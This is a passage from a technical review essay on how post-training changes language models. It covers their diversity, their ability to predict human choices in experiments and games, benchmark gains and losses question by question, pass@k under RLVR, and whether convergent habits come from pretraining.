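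Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether that is the better choice. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. For each response, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did. The penalty is 0.22 if the model gave the response a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

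In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between two sets of scores by how widely the scores vary. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small, so these losses are slight.

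The losses have grown across generations of Qwen models, the one family in which Binz and colleagues compared generations. The average gap between instruction-tuned models and their base models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the ability was growing while post-training removed more of it. Two plausible reasons are that post-training has become heavier and that a better base model has more to lose.

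Excess confidence, a loss of calibration, may account for some of the post-trained models' worse scores, but post-training also changed which response the models considered most likely. If 60% of people choose the left of two options, a model that gives left a probability of 0.6 receives an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 receives 1.23, even though both favour the left option and are right equally often. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's favoured response matched the person's, using experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models did worse on this measure too.

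For this reason, the Psych-201 results mostly measure how well models predict people, and only partly unpredictability. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make systematic mistakes when they reason, and a model that has learned to give correct answers may stop predicting those mistakes and so predict people's answers less accurately.

The prompts don't seem to cause the losses. The main results use plain transcripts, and adding the chat format made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details hardly helped any model, with changes in score between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02. That also casts doubt on personas as a way to restore the differences between individuals that Murthy and colleagues found missing.

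Training after pretraining can also improve these predictions. Centaur is a model fine-tuned on the experiments in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks absent from its training, it predicted people better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That gain is larger than any of the average losses above, so the losses come from what developers train models to do, not from further training itself. But Centaur was trained only to predict human responses, so the result does not show whether one model could do this and also be a good assistant.

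### Games with a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) has the broadest comparison, with 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families. Both models in a pair came from the same developer. All the models have open weights, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions.

The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game that last several rounds. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decides whether to believe a seller who profits from every sale. In negotiation, a buyer and seller haggle over a price. The fourth kind consists of simple games repeated ten times, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.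 The people played against language models or against moves prepared with one, but no participant knew this for certain.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far. They divided the probability it assigned to "accept" (or the equivalent) by the total probability it assigned to all permitted decisions. They then correlated the results with people's actual decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

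Base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. The score was 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the repeated games. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of West and Potts's base models, had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions in bargaining and 0.35 in negotiation, while both of Llama-Instruct's correlations were close to zero. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions.

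The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues counted fewer than half of them. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on permitted decisions, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. It makes sense not to rank two models that both fail, but the filters increased the base models' reported advantage. With the filters, base models won by 9.7 to 1. With all 480 comparisons included, they won 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1. Base models stayed ahead at every filter setting the researchers tried.

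The 120 comparisons are also not fully independent. Qwen models make up 32 of the pairs, some pairs share a base model, and every pair was tested on the same human decisions. The tally is good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but the tiny probabilities that Shapira and colleagues report for it overstate the certainty because they assume independent comparisons.

Prompt format explains little of the result. In the main comparison, each base model received plain text and each aligned model received its usual chat format. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 wordings, such as asking for a prediction of what a human would do or describing the player as selfish. The base models gave too few valid answers with four of them. Across the other ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons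 in bargaining and negotiation.

### Where aligned models predict people better

The same 120 pairs of base and aligned models produced the opposite result when the games had no history. Shapira and colleagues tested them on 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two actions, with about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models predicted these choices better in 57 of the 71 pairs that passed the filters, a ratio of 4.1 to 1. They also did better in all twelve types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. So aligned models tend to predict people better when a game like this is played once, while base models tend to do better when it is played ten times.

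Aligned models also won on lotteries, by 62 pairs to 28 (2.2 to 1). The lotteries were 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). A lottery has no opponent, so this advantage can't depend on understanding what another player will do.

The reversal also occurs within the longer games. In the first round, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games. The swing is large in all three, although the first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are weak evidence on their own, since a fair coin would produce leads at least that large a fifth of the time or more.

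Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias towards normative behaviour, meaning what people should do under a theory or social norm. In the one-shot games, people's choices followed the Nash equilibrium fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28 on average). As a game goes on, people repay generosity, punish betrayal and act on what they have learned about their opponent. A model that predicts textbook behaviour will miss more of this in each round.

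The reversals suggest that post-training did not just erase knowledge about people, since aligned models should then predict people worse everywhere. The normative account fits better, but it is still partly conjecture. Aligned models could also do better on textbook games because those games are common in training data, and the researchers leave open which feature of longer games gives base models their advantage.

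These results are in some tension with Psych-201, where post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choices. The scoring may explain the difference. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to an option that 60% of people choose, and 0.1 to one that 40% choose, can still correlate highly with people's choices, but the logarithmic scoring that Binz and colleagues used penalises it heavily. Another possible explanation is that the Psych-201 transcripts include each participant's earlier responses, while the lotteries came with no history.

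### Gains and losses, question by question

These studies of human behaviour show losses from post-training but don't measure what the same models gained on benchmarks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) looks for losses within the benchmarks. An average score can hide them, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. The study compares nearly 30 pairs of models on the same questions, where each pair is a model before and after a stage of training. It counts answers that went from right to wrong as lost and answers that went from wrong to right as gained.

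Lucky guesses distort both counts. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions, before and after training, will go from right to wrong on 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of them without forgetting anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. With k options, a guessing model gets one question right for every k − 1 it gets wrong, so the expected share of losses due to luck is

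(share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after.

They subtract this from the raw count and correct the gains in the same way. The method assumes that a model spreads its guesses evenly and that its guesses after training don't depend on its earlier ones. The first assumption is questionable because post-trained models rarely choose evenly. However, a second measure, which counted only answers that agreed across repeated runs, produced much the same pattern.

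Instruction tuning changed far more answers than the averages suggest. The figures below are percentages of questions, after the correction for guessing.

| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | Qwen2.5 32B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
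| Multiple-choice mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B's overall score barely moved, yet more than a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The model improved clearly on mathematics and also gained on science, but it lost on culture and general knowledge. A developer who looked only at the average or only at mathematics would miss those losses.

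The category names are broader than the tasks they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and "general knowledge" includes a test of counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly because they showed similar patterns of loss and gain, which exaggerates the contrast between categories. The results are better evidence that losses are concentrated in particular tasks than that post-training reduces knowledge of culture in general.

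A model that no longer answers a question correctly after post-training may also still have the relevant knowledge. The base models received worked examples that showed the answer format, while the post-trained models received instructions and reasoned before answering. Some models trained heavily on code put the correct answer inside a program. Using another language model to recover such answers reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall trends unchanged.

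The size of the loss depends on the model and the training data. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, overall losses fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Reasoning training that started from a base model often brought large gains with modest losses. QwQ-32B, for example, gained 54.8% of free-form mathematics questions and lost 1.1%. Its loss across all questions was 5.4%. Narrow training did much worse. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%.

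So a model's benchmark gains can hide losses on particular kinds of question. But these losses resemble InstructGPT's drops in reading comprehension more than West and Potts's results on random numbers and poems, because nearly all the questions have one correct answer.

| Task | Families | Direction after post-training | Size of effect | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to a factual question (Liu) | Qwen3, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | Less varied in Qwen3 and Mistral; almost unchanged in Llama 3.1 with Tulu 3 | Clusters: 9.26 to 3.58; 9.28 to 8.01; 9.46 to 9.31 | Variety of wording |
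| Colours and similarity judgements (Murthy and colleagues) | Mistral, Gemma, Llama 2 | Generally less varied | No model near the human level | Differences between simulated people |
| Next-token prediction (Li and colleagues) | Llama 2, OLMo | Worse | Higher perplexity across nine text collections | Predicting text |
| Continuing its own text (Li and colleagues) | Llama 2 | More predictable | Top token near 0.9, against below 0.7 | Unpredictability |
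| Responses in psychology experiments (Binz and colleagues) | Qwen3, Llama 3, Olmo 3 | Worse | d of 0.07 to 0.14 | Predicting people |
| Games over several rounds (Shapira and colleagues) | 23 families | Worse | Base models win 213 to 22, or 380 to 100 unfiltered | Predicting people |
| One-shot games (Shapira and colleagues) | 71 pairs from the same set | Better | Aligned models win 57 to 14 | Predicting people |
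| Lotteries (Shapira and colleagues) | 90 pairs from the same set | Better | Aligned models win 62 to 28 | Predicting people |
| First round of longer games (Shapira and colleagues) | Pairs from the same set | Better, clearly so only in bargaining | Aligned models win 61 to 32, 39 to 33 and 30 to 23 | Predicting people |
| Benchmark questions, one by one (Harmon and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Mixed | Llama 3.1 8B loses 10.8% and gains 11.4% | Knowledge and reasoning |

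## The view that useful variety survives once quality is counted

A count of different answers doesn't measure useful variety if it includes bad answers. A program that prints random letters would score high on such a count, though its output is useless. Liu's clusters included wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions as well as right ones. If post-training mostly removes bad answers, a fall in the count may mean that the model has improved.

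Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the smaller model West and Potts tested, shows how much quality can rise as variety falls. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Model | Diversity (clusters of answers) | Quality (reward score) |
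|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, while the Instruct model's quality score was 5.95 times as high.

These ratios don't show which model is more useful. Reward scores need not have a meaningful zero, and adding 5 points to both models' scores would reduce the quality ratio from 5.95 to 2.0 without changing either model. The averages also don't show whether the base model's extra clusters contained any good answers.

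### Counting only answers that are valid and different

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combined the two quantities in one measure, which they call effective semantic diversity. They draw K answers to a prompt, discard the invalid ones and count the different meanings among the rest:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among the valid answers ÷ K.

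Because the formula divides by all K answers, every invalid answer lowers the score as much as a repeat does.

Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, but only two are valid. It scores 0.2. An aligned model gives ten similar answers, nine of them valid, and those nine contain four different ideas, so it scores 0.4. Counting different answers regardless of validity would put the base model ahead by ten to at most five, but the aligned model supplies twice as many usable ideas.

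The aligned model's valid answers are still more repetitive than the base model's. The base model's two valid answers differ from each other. If the aligned model's four ideas turn up three, two, two and two times, 30 of the 36 possible pairs of valid answers differ, or 83%. The aligned model scores higher on useful variety because it gives so many more valid answers that they outweigh the repetition.

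### Different programs from the same prompt

Shypula and colleagues tested this with computer programs, because a computer can check both whether a program works and what it does. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the outline of a function. One prompt, for instance, describes sets of four real numbers but leaves open how the function should process them.

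Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced output for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all test inputs, even if their code looked different.

The study covered 19 models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including all the models West and Potts used. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, and a positive figure means the second group scored higher.

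| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Variety of program structure | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then all post-trained | 1.33 | 1.34 | −1.10 | −0.47 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.90 | −0.63 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 |

Post-trained models wrote programs that looked more alike, yet a batch of 32 contained more working programs that did different things. The gain from SFT to DPO is small enough to be due to chance, but the gain from SFT to reinforcement learning is not. These values of d are much larger than those from Psych-201, partly because each score is averaged over all 108 prompts, which removes most of the ordinary variation.

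Preference tuning preserves semantic diversity, as the paper's abstract says, only when the whole batch is counted. When Shypula and colleagues looked at valid programs alone, models trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves far more than SFT models (d = −3.12). DPO models also repeated themselves more than SFT models (d = −0.71), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So preference training narrowed the range of good answers while producing many more of them, as in the example of the ten answers. Karouzos and colleagues separate the same two effects in Olmo 3.

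Liu's character pairs, discussed earlier, measure form rather than content, and a model can lose variety in its wording without losing any ideas. That loss hardly matters in a program, but wording is much of why people read poems. A reader loses something when five poems about sleep all begin with "Softly", even if each makes a different point.

"Valid" is also a weak requirement here. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and functions that add one, two and three to the input count as three different meanings. The test counts how many different working programs a model writes in 32 attempts, whether or not anyone would want them. Base models score lower partly because they often fail to produce code that runs.

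### Who decides what is good

In the example of the ten answers, the base model scores lower because only two of its answers pass. If a more lenient judge passed six of them, the base model would score 0.6, and the aligned model could score at most 0.5. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how strict the judge is.

Quality is easier to judge objectively in programs than in ordinary writing. To extend their method to writing, Shypula and colleagues used ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini score each answer's quality and the similarity between pairs of answers. One version of their measure set a hard threshold at half the maximum quality score, and the other multiplied the quality and diversity scores.

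The base models were far more diverse than the post-trained ones on all three tasks when quality was left out, with a d of more than 3. Once quality was included, the post-trained models led on all three, with a d of 0.80 to 1.69 depending on the task and the version. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the judge's quality scores.

The advantage of preference-tuned models over SFT models was smaller, at 0.41 to 0.62 in creative and argumentative writing. In brainstorming, the advantage was 0.15 with multiplied scores and −0.02 with the hard threshold, and chance could easily produce either difference. This weakens the case for preference tuning, since brainstorming is the task where people most want many different ideas.

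The paper's raw scores for natural-language tasks are also less uniform than these averages. Llama-Instruct scored below its base model on effective semantic diversity at both sizes and with all three kinds of prompt. The SFT, DPO and final versions of the 8B Tulu 3 model scored nearly the same, between 18.1% and 19.8%. Whether post-training increases useful variety may depend on the recipe, as the size of the raw loss does.

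The scoring rules for creative writing show how a quality filter can remove originality. GPT-4.1 mini scored each story from 1 to 10 on six criteria, only one of which was originality. The others included readability, relevance to the prompt, plot and control of grammar. To pass the hard threshold, a story needed more than half of the 60 possible points. A polished but derivative story with 7 on the other five criteria and 1 for originality would pass with 36 points, while a rough but highly original story with 4 on the other five and 10 for originality would fail with 30.

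Novelty also differs from diversity, though both can suffer when a model becomes predictable. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define diversity as how much a model's answers vary, and novelty as how far a single answer departs from what is common. A model can therefore give many different answers that are all commonplace, or give the same unusual answer every time. They tested 17 language models on eight creative tasks, from inventing new uses for a bottle to solving mathematics problems in unfamiliar ways. Across different kinds of task, models that did well on quality tended to do well on diversity too, but novelty often had a weak or negative correlation with the other scores.

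Hou and colleagues' results show that a high score for quality and diversity doesn't guarantee novelty, but they don't show that judges prefer pleasant writing to original writing. The study also didn't compare base models with aligned ones. West and Potts's poetry contests are more relevant. Originality and preference were almost unrelated there, so a filter based on people's preferences would be about as likely to discard an original poem as an unoriginal one.

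### How many answers someone can check

The number of answers matters as much as the judge. Suppose 90% of an aligned model's answers are valid, spread evenly over five ideas, while only 20% of a base model's answers are valid, spread evenly over 100 ideas. In a batch of ten answers, the aligned model will produce about 4.3 different valid ideas and the base model about 2. In a batch of 100, the aligned model will produce all five of its ideas and the base model about 18.

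Shypula and colleagues used a fixed batch of 32 and say that later work should check whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others. Their results are good evidence that post-training usually helps a person who reads a few dozen answers at most. Few people would read 80 bad answers to find the 18 ideas in the example. But when software can check the answers, large batches take little effort to check, and the base model's rarer ideas become valuable.

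### When base models solve more problems

Math problems are a sharper test because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, so variety among wrong answers doesn't raise the score. If post-training removed only wrong attempts, the trained model would match or beat its base model at every k.

In practice, base models often overtake models trained with RLVR as k grows. Oh and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage in tasks that require tools. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that the decline at large k shows RLVR does not give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* but dispute that conclusion.

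Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, on about 7,500 problems. In each of 20 passes through the problems (epochs), the model made eight attempts at every problem, and training rewarded the correct ones. The table compares the base model with two trained versions. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, and BBG is their own method, designed to prevent the loss. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems similar to the training problems, and AIME 2025 is a much harder competition.

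| Test and model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 26.2% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

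On MATH-500, GRPO raised the single-attempt score by 13 points, but with eight attempts per problem the base model already solved more. The losses were larger on two tests of intermediate difficulty. Training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on MinervaMath. Some of the variety that RLVR removed had therefore been producing correct answers.

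Pass@k still overstates useful variety somewhat, because it checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model that tries many different numbers is more likely to find the right answer by chance than a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the loss a higher temperature would undo.

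### The overtraining account

According to Chen and colleagues, the decline comes from continuing to train on problems that the model can already solve. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose it gets one of its eight training attempts right, which suggests that p is about 1/8. Its chance of failing all of 256 attempts would then be (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15. Further training on that problem can raise the single-attempt score but can hardly improve pass@256, and it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often.

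One success in eight attempts is only rough evidence about p. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will get at least one success about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, which leaves a little room to improve. But the point holds for most problems the model has solved at least once.

This arithmetic explains why such training brings no benefit at large k, but not why it does harm. Making a model surer of its solution to one problem should not, by itself, make it worse at another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) supply the rest of the explanation in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the count from an equal number of answers drawn from the model as it was before that training. The model undergoing reinforcement learning was ahead at first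 but had solved fewer questions by the end.

Song and colleagues' algorithm learns nothing directly from a question on which every attempt fails, so if training on one question had no effect on others, reinforcement learning could not have fallen behind. But they found that the narrowing spread from solved questions to unsolved ones, where the model also tried fewer different answers. They saw this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-Instruct, although Llama-Instruct had already been post-trained before the experiment.

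The timing of the losses partly supports the overtraining account. Chen and colleagues averaged the OlympiadBench and MinervaMath scores. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But the base model averaged about 26.5% on a single attempt and 79.7% at pass@256, so stopping at epoch 5 would have kept nearly all of the single-attempt gain and avoided only about half of the pass@256 loss.

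Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test by varying which problems the model trained on. When it trained only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Ordinary RLVR also made some problems solvable that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before, which hid the gain in the total. The decline in pass@k at large k is therefore weak evidence that RLVR teaches nothing new.

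Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) turns this into a training rule. It weights each problem by the likely improvement in pass@k from further training on it, with k set to 16 in the main experiments. Under its formula, a problem with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6, one with a single success gets about 2.1, and one with four or more gets 0. When all eight attempts fail, there is no correct answer to reward, so training can only make the failed attempts less likely. Chen and colleagues combined BBG with an existing method that gives less weight to rewards for correct answers.

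BBG was the only method tested whose pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four tests. Its 10-point lead on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30, but the larger tests show the same recovery. BBG kept between 74% and 85% of GRPO's single-attempt gain on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, so most of that gain did not require any loss in pass@256. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models or broader training.

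### When the spread is the quality

All of these measures score answers one at a time and then count the different good ones. That works for a user who wants a few usable story ideas or one correct proof, but not for a task like rolling a fair die, where only the frequency of each face matters.

Effective semantic diversity is almost the same for a fair die and a skewed one. In 32 rolls, a fair die shows 5.98 different faces on average, for a score of 0.187. A die that lands on four half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time shows 5.83 on average, for a score of 0.182. The scores are this close even though the second die is much easier to predict.

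So the aligned models' losses on random numbers, Rock Paper Scissors and Hide and Seek remain however strictly we judge quality. The same is true of predicting people, because a model that stands in for survey respondents has to give each answer as often as people do, including the mistaken ones. Filtering for quality would remove some of the answers it needs to reproduce.

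## The view that post-training exposes habits the base model already had

Some of the answers that aligned models give most often were already the most common ones from their base models, as 7 was in West and Potts's tests. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, generalise from this pattern, arguing that language models probably learn to converge on a few answers during pretraining and that post-training only reveals or magnifies the habit. If they are right, changing the post-training may do little to restore variety.

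This claim is about where the habit comes from, and it leaves open whether an aligned model can still give varied answers when prompted for them in the right way.

### One hundred open-ended requests

Fortier and colleagues first looked for the post-training stage at which answers become alike. They took 100 open-ended requests, such as naming three instrumental songs for a rainy night, and sampled 50 answers to each from every post-training stage of two Tulu 3 and two Olmo 3 models. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of answers, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

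The average was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and it ended between 0.81 and 0.84. Nearly the same requests drew the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end. Later stages therefore mostly strengthened a pattern already present after SFT, although they added more in Tulu 3 (about 0.1 in the 8B model) than in Olmo 3 (about 0.04 in the 7B model).

Fortier and colleagues left out the base models to keep the prompts the same, so this comparison can't show whether SFT created the pattern or exposed it. The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. Fifty answers to one request share a topic and often a format, so they would score well above zero even if their ideas varied a lot.

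### Adding metaphors to the training data

To test whether post-training creates habits or exposes ones the base model already had, Fortier and colleagues did their own supervised fine-tuning of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They trained it on 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected to see.

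The trained model still favoured certain images. Across 100 metaphors per topic, it most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, though its images for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of answers. The model could not have copied these pairings from the new examples, so it most likely learned them in pretraining. This is the paper's best evidence that the habit began there.

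Fortier and colleagues then added a single metaphor for each topic and retrained the model from its base version. When the new metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. When it used food ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon"), the model never repeated the image. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

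The results fit equally well with a less dramatic account, in which one example multiplies the odds of any image by the same factor. Adding the favourite image raised its average share from 39% to 69%, which multiplies its odds by about 3.5. If a sandwich began with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same factor would raise it to 3.5 in 10,000. A sample of 100 metaphors would then contain a sandwich only about 3% of the time, so the test would almost certainly miss what the model had learned from the example.

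The model began to use the sandwich metaphor once the training data contained five to seven copies of it, still less than 1% of the examples. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. Their reply is a fair defence of the claim that pretraining matters, but it doesn't support the claim that SFT can't introduce new habits.

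The model didn't copy the food metaphors, but training on them lowered the average share of its favourite images from 39% to 32%. The main runs trained only a small add-on. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment while updating all of the model's weights, the favourite's share fell on all five topics. For nostalgia, the share of answers that used photographs fell from 79% to 32% after the model was trained on one metaphor about a cupcake. With 100 answers per topic, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but this one is too large for that. Fortier and colleagues suggest that diversifying the instruction data might not directly solve the problem, but these drops give some reason to think it could help.

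### Base models with an assistant's opening

A direct test of the pretraining account is to look for convergence in base models. Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about [topic]: [topic] is ...". With only that prompt, the metaphors were varied and often odd, such as nostalgia as a rusty bicycle left in the shed. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as an assistant might, the base models converged. The table shows each base model's most common image and its share of answers, alongside the favourites of the fine-tuned Llama model.

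| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Olmo 3 7B, base | Qwen3 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

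Time is an extreme case. On the other four topics, the top image averages 34%, a clear preference but not a collapse. Fine-tuning Llama also replaced the base model's top image on three of the five topics, and Fortier and colleagues found further changes in Meta's Llama-Instruct. They suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

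Their tests with worked examples support that. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, the Llama base model described time as a river in 82% of answers. When it began with three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, that share fell to 27%, and most of the other answers used 26 images other than rivers and thieves. How much the base model converges therefore depends on what kind of text it appears to be continuing, so it has no fixed degree of convergence for post-training to reveal.

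The assistant's opening may also introduce the effects of post-training indirectly, because recent pretraining data contains text written by chatbots, which typically begins with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." A base model that continues this opening with a river may be imitating earlier aligned models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other models, perhaps because it saw more assistant-like text in pretraining. They did not examine any pretraining data, and report only a preliminary finding that word frequency in such data can't by itself predict which answers a model converges on.

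Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, reached a similar view with a broader measure. They used the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, computed from the average entropy. It was typically two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models. They also had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying the next word whenever the base model's confidence in it was low. Most of these insertions came early in an answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. A few assistant-like words seem to be enough to elicit a narrow range of continuations that the base model had already learned. But an aligned model chose those words, so some of the narrowness may have come from its choices.

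*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a cleaner test for mathematics, one that controlled the pretraining data. It used models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer sets. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. This supports the idea that post-training selects among habits from pretraining, and it shows that "revealing" one habit can involve suppressing others.

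### Where random choices settle

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, traced the same process in random choices. They used 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50, and began the model's answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". For each opening they collected 2,000 valid answers from every stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B, including the base models.

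In the base models, the opening made a large difference. When the task was to pick a digit, one opening produced a peak at 7 and another a strong preference for 1. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one that the base model had already produced with one of the 100 openings. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed, after the small crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

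Later training mostly concentrated probability on the seed's most probable options. Samanta and colleagues added up the probability each stage gave to the options that made up 90% of the seed's probability. By the last stage, the total was about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. The exception was the task of choosing a number from 1 to 500.

Samanta and colleagues chose each seed after seeing the SFT model's answers, by picking the closest match among the 100 base distributions, so their results don't show that the base model's preferences predicted the outcome. With that many candidates, one may well be close. They also report that a seed from one model family fits the other, but they chose those seeds in the same way. As they acknowledge, identifying the seed before training is still an open problem.

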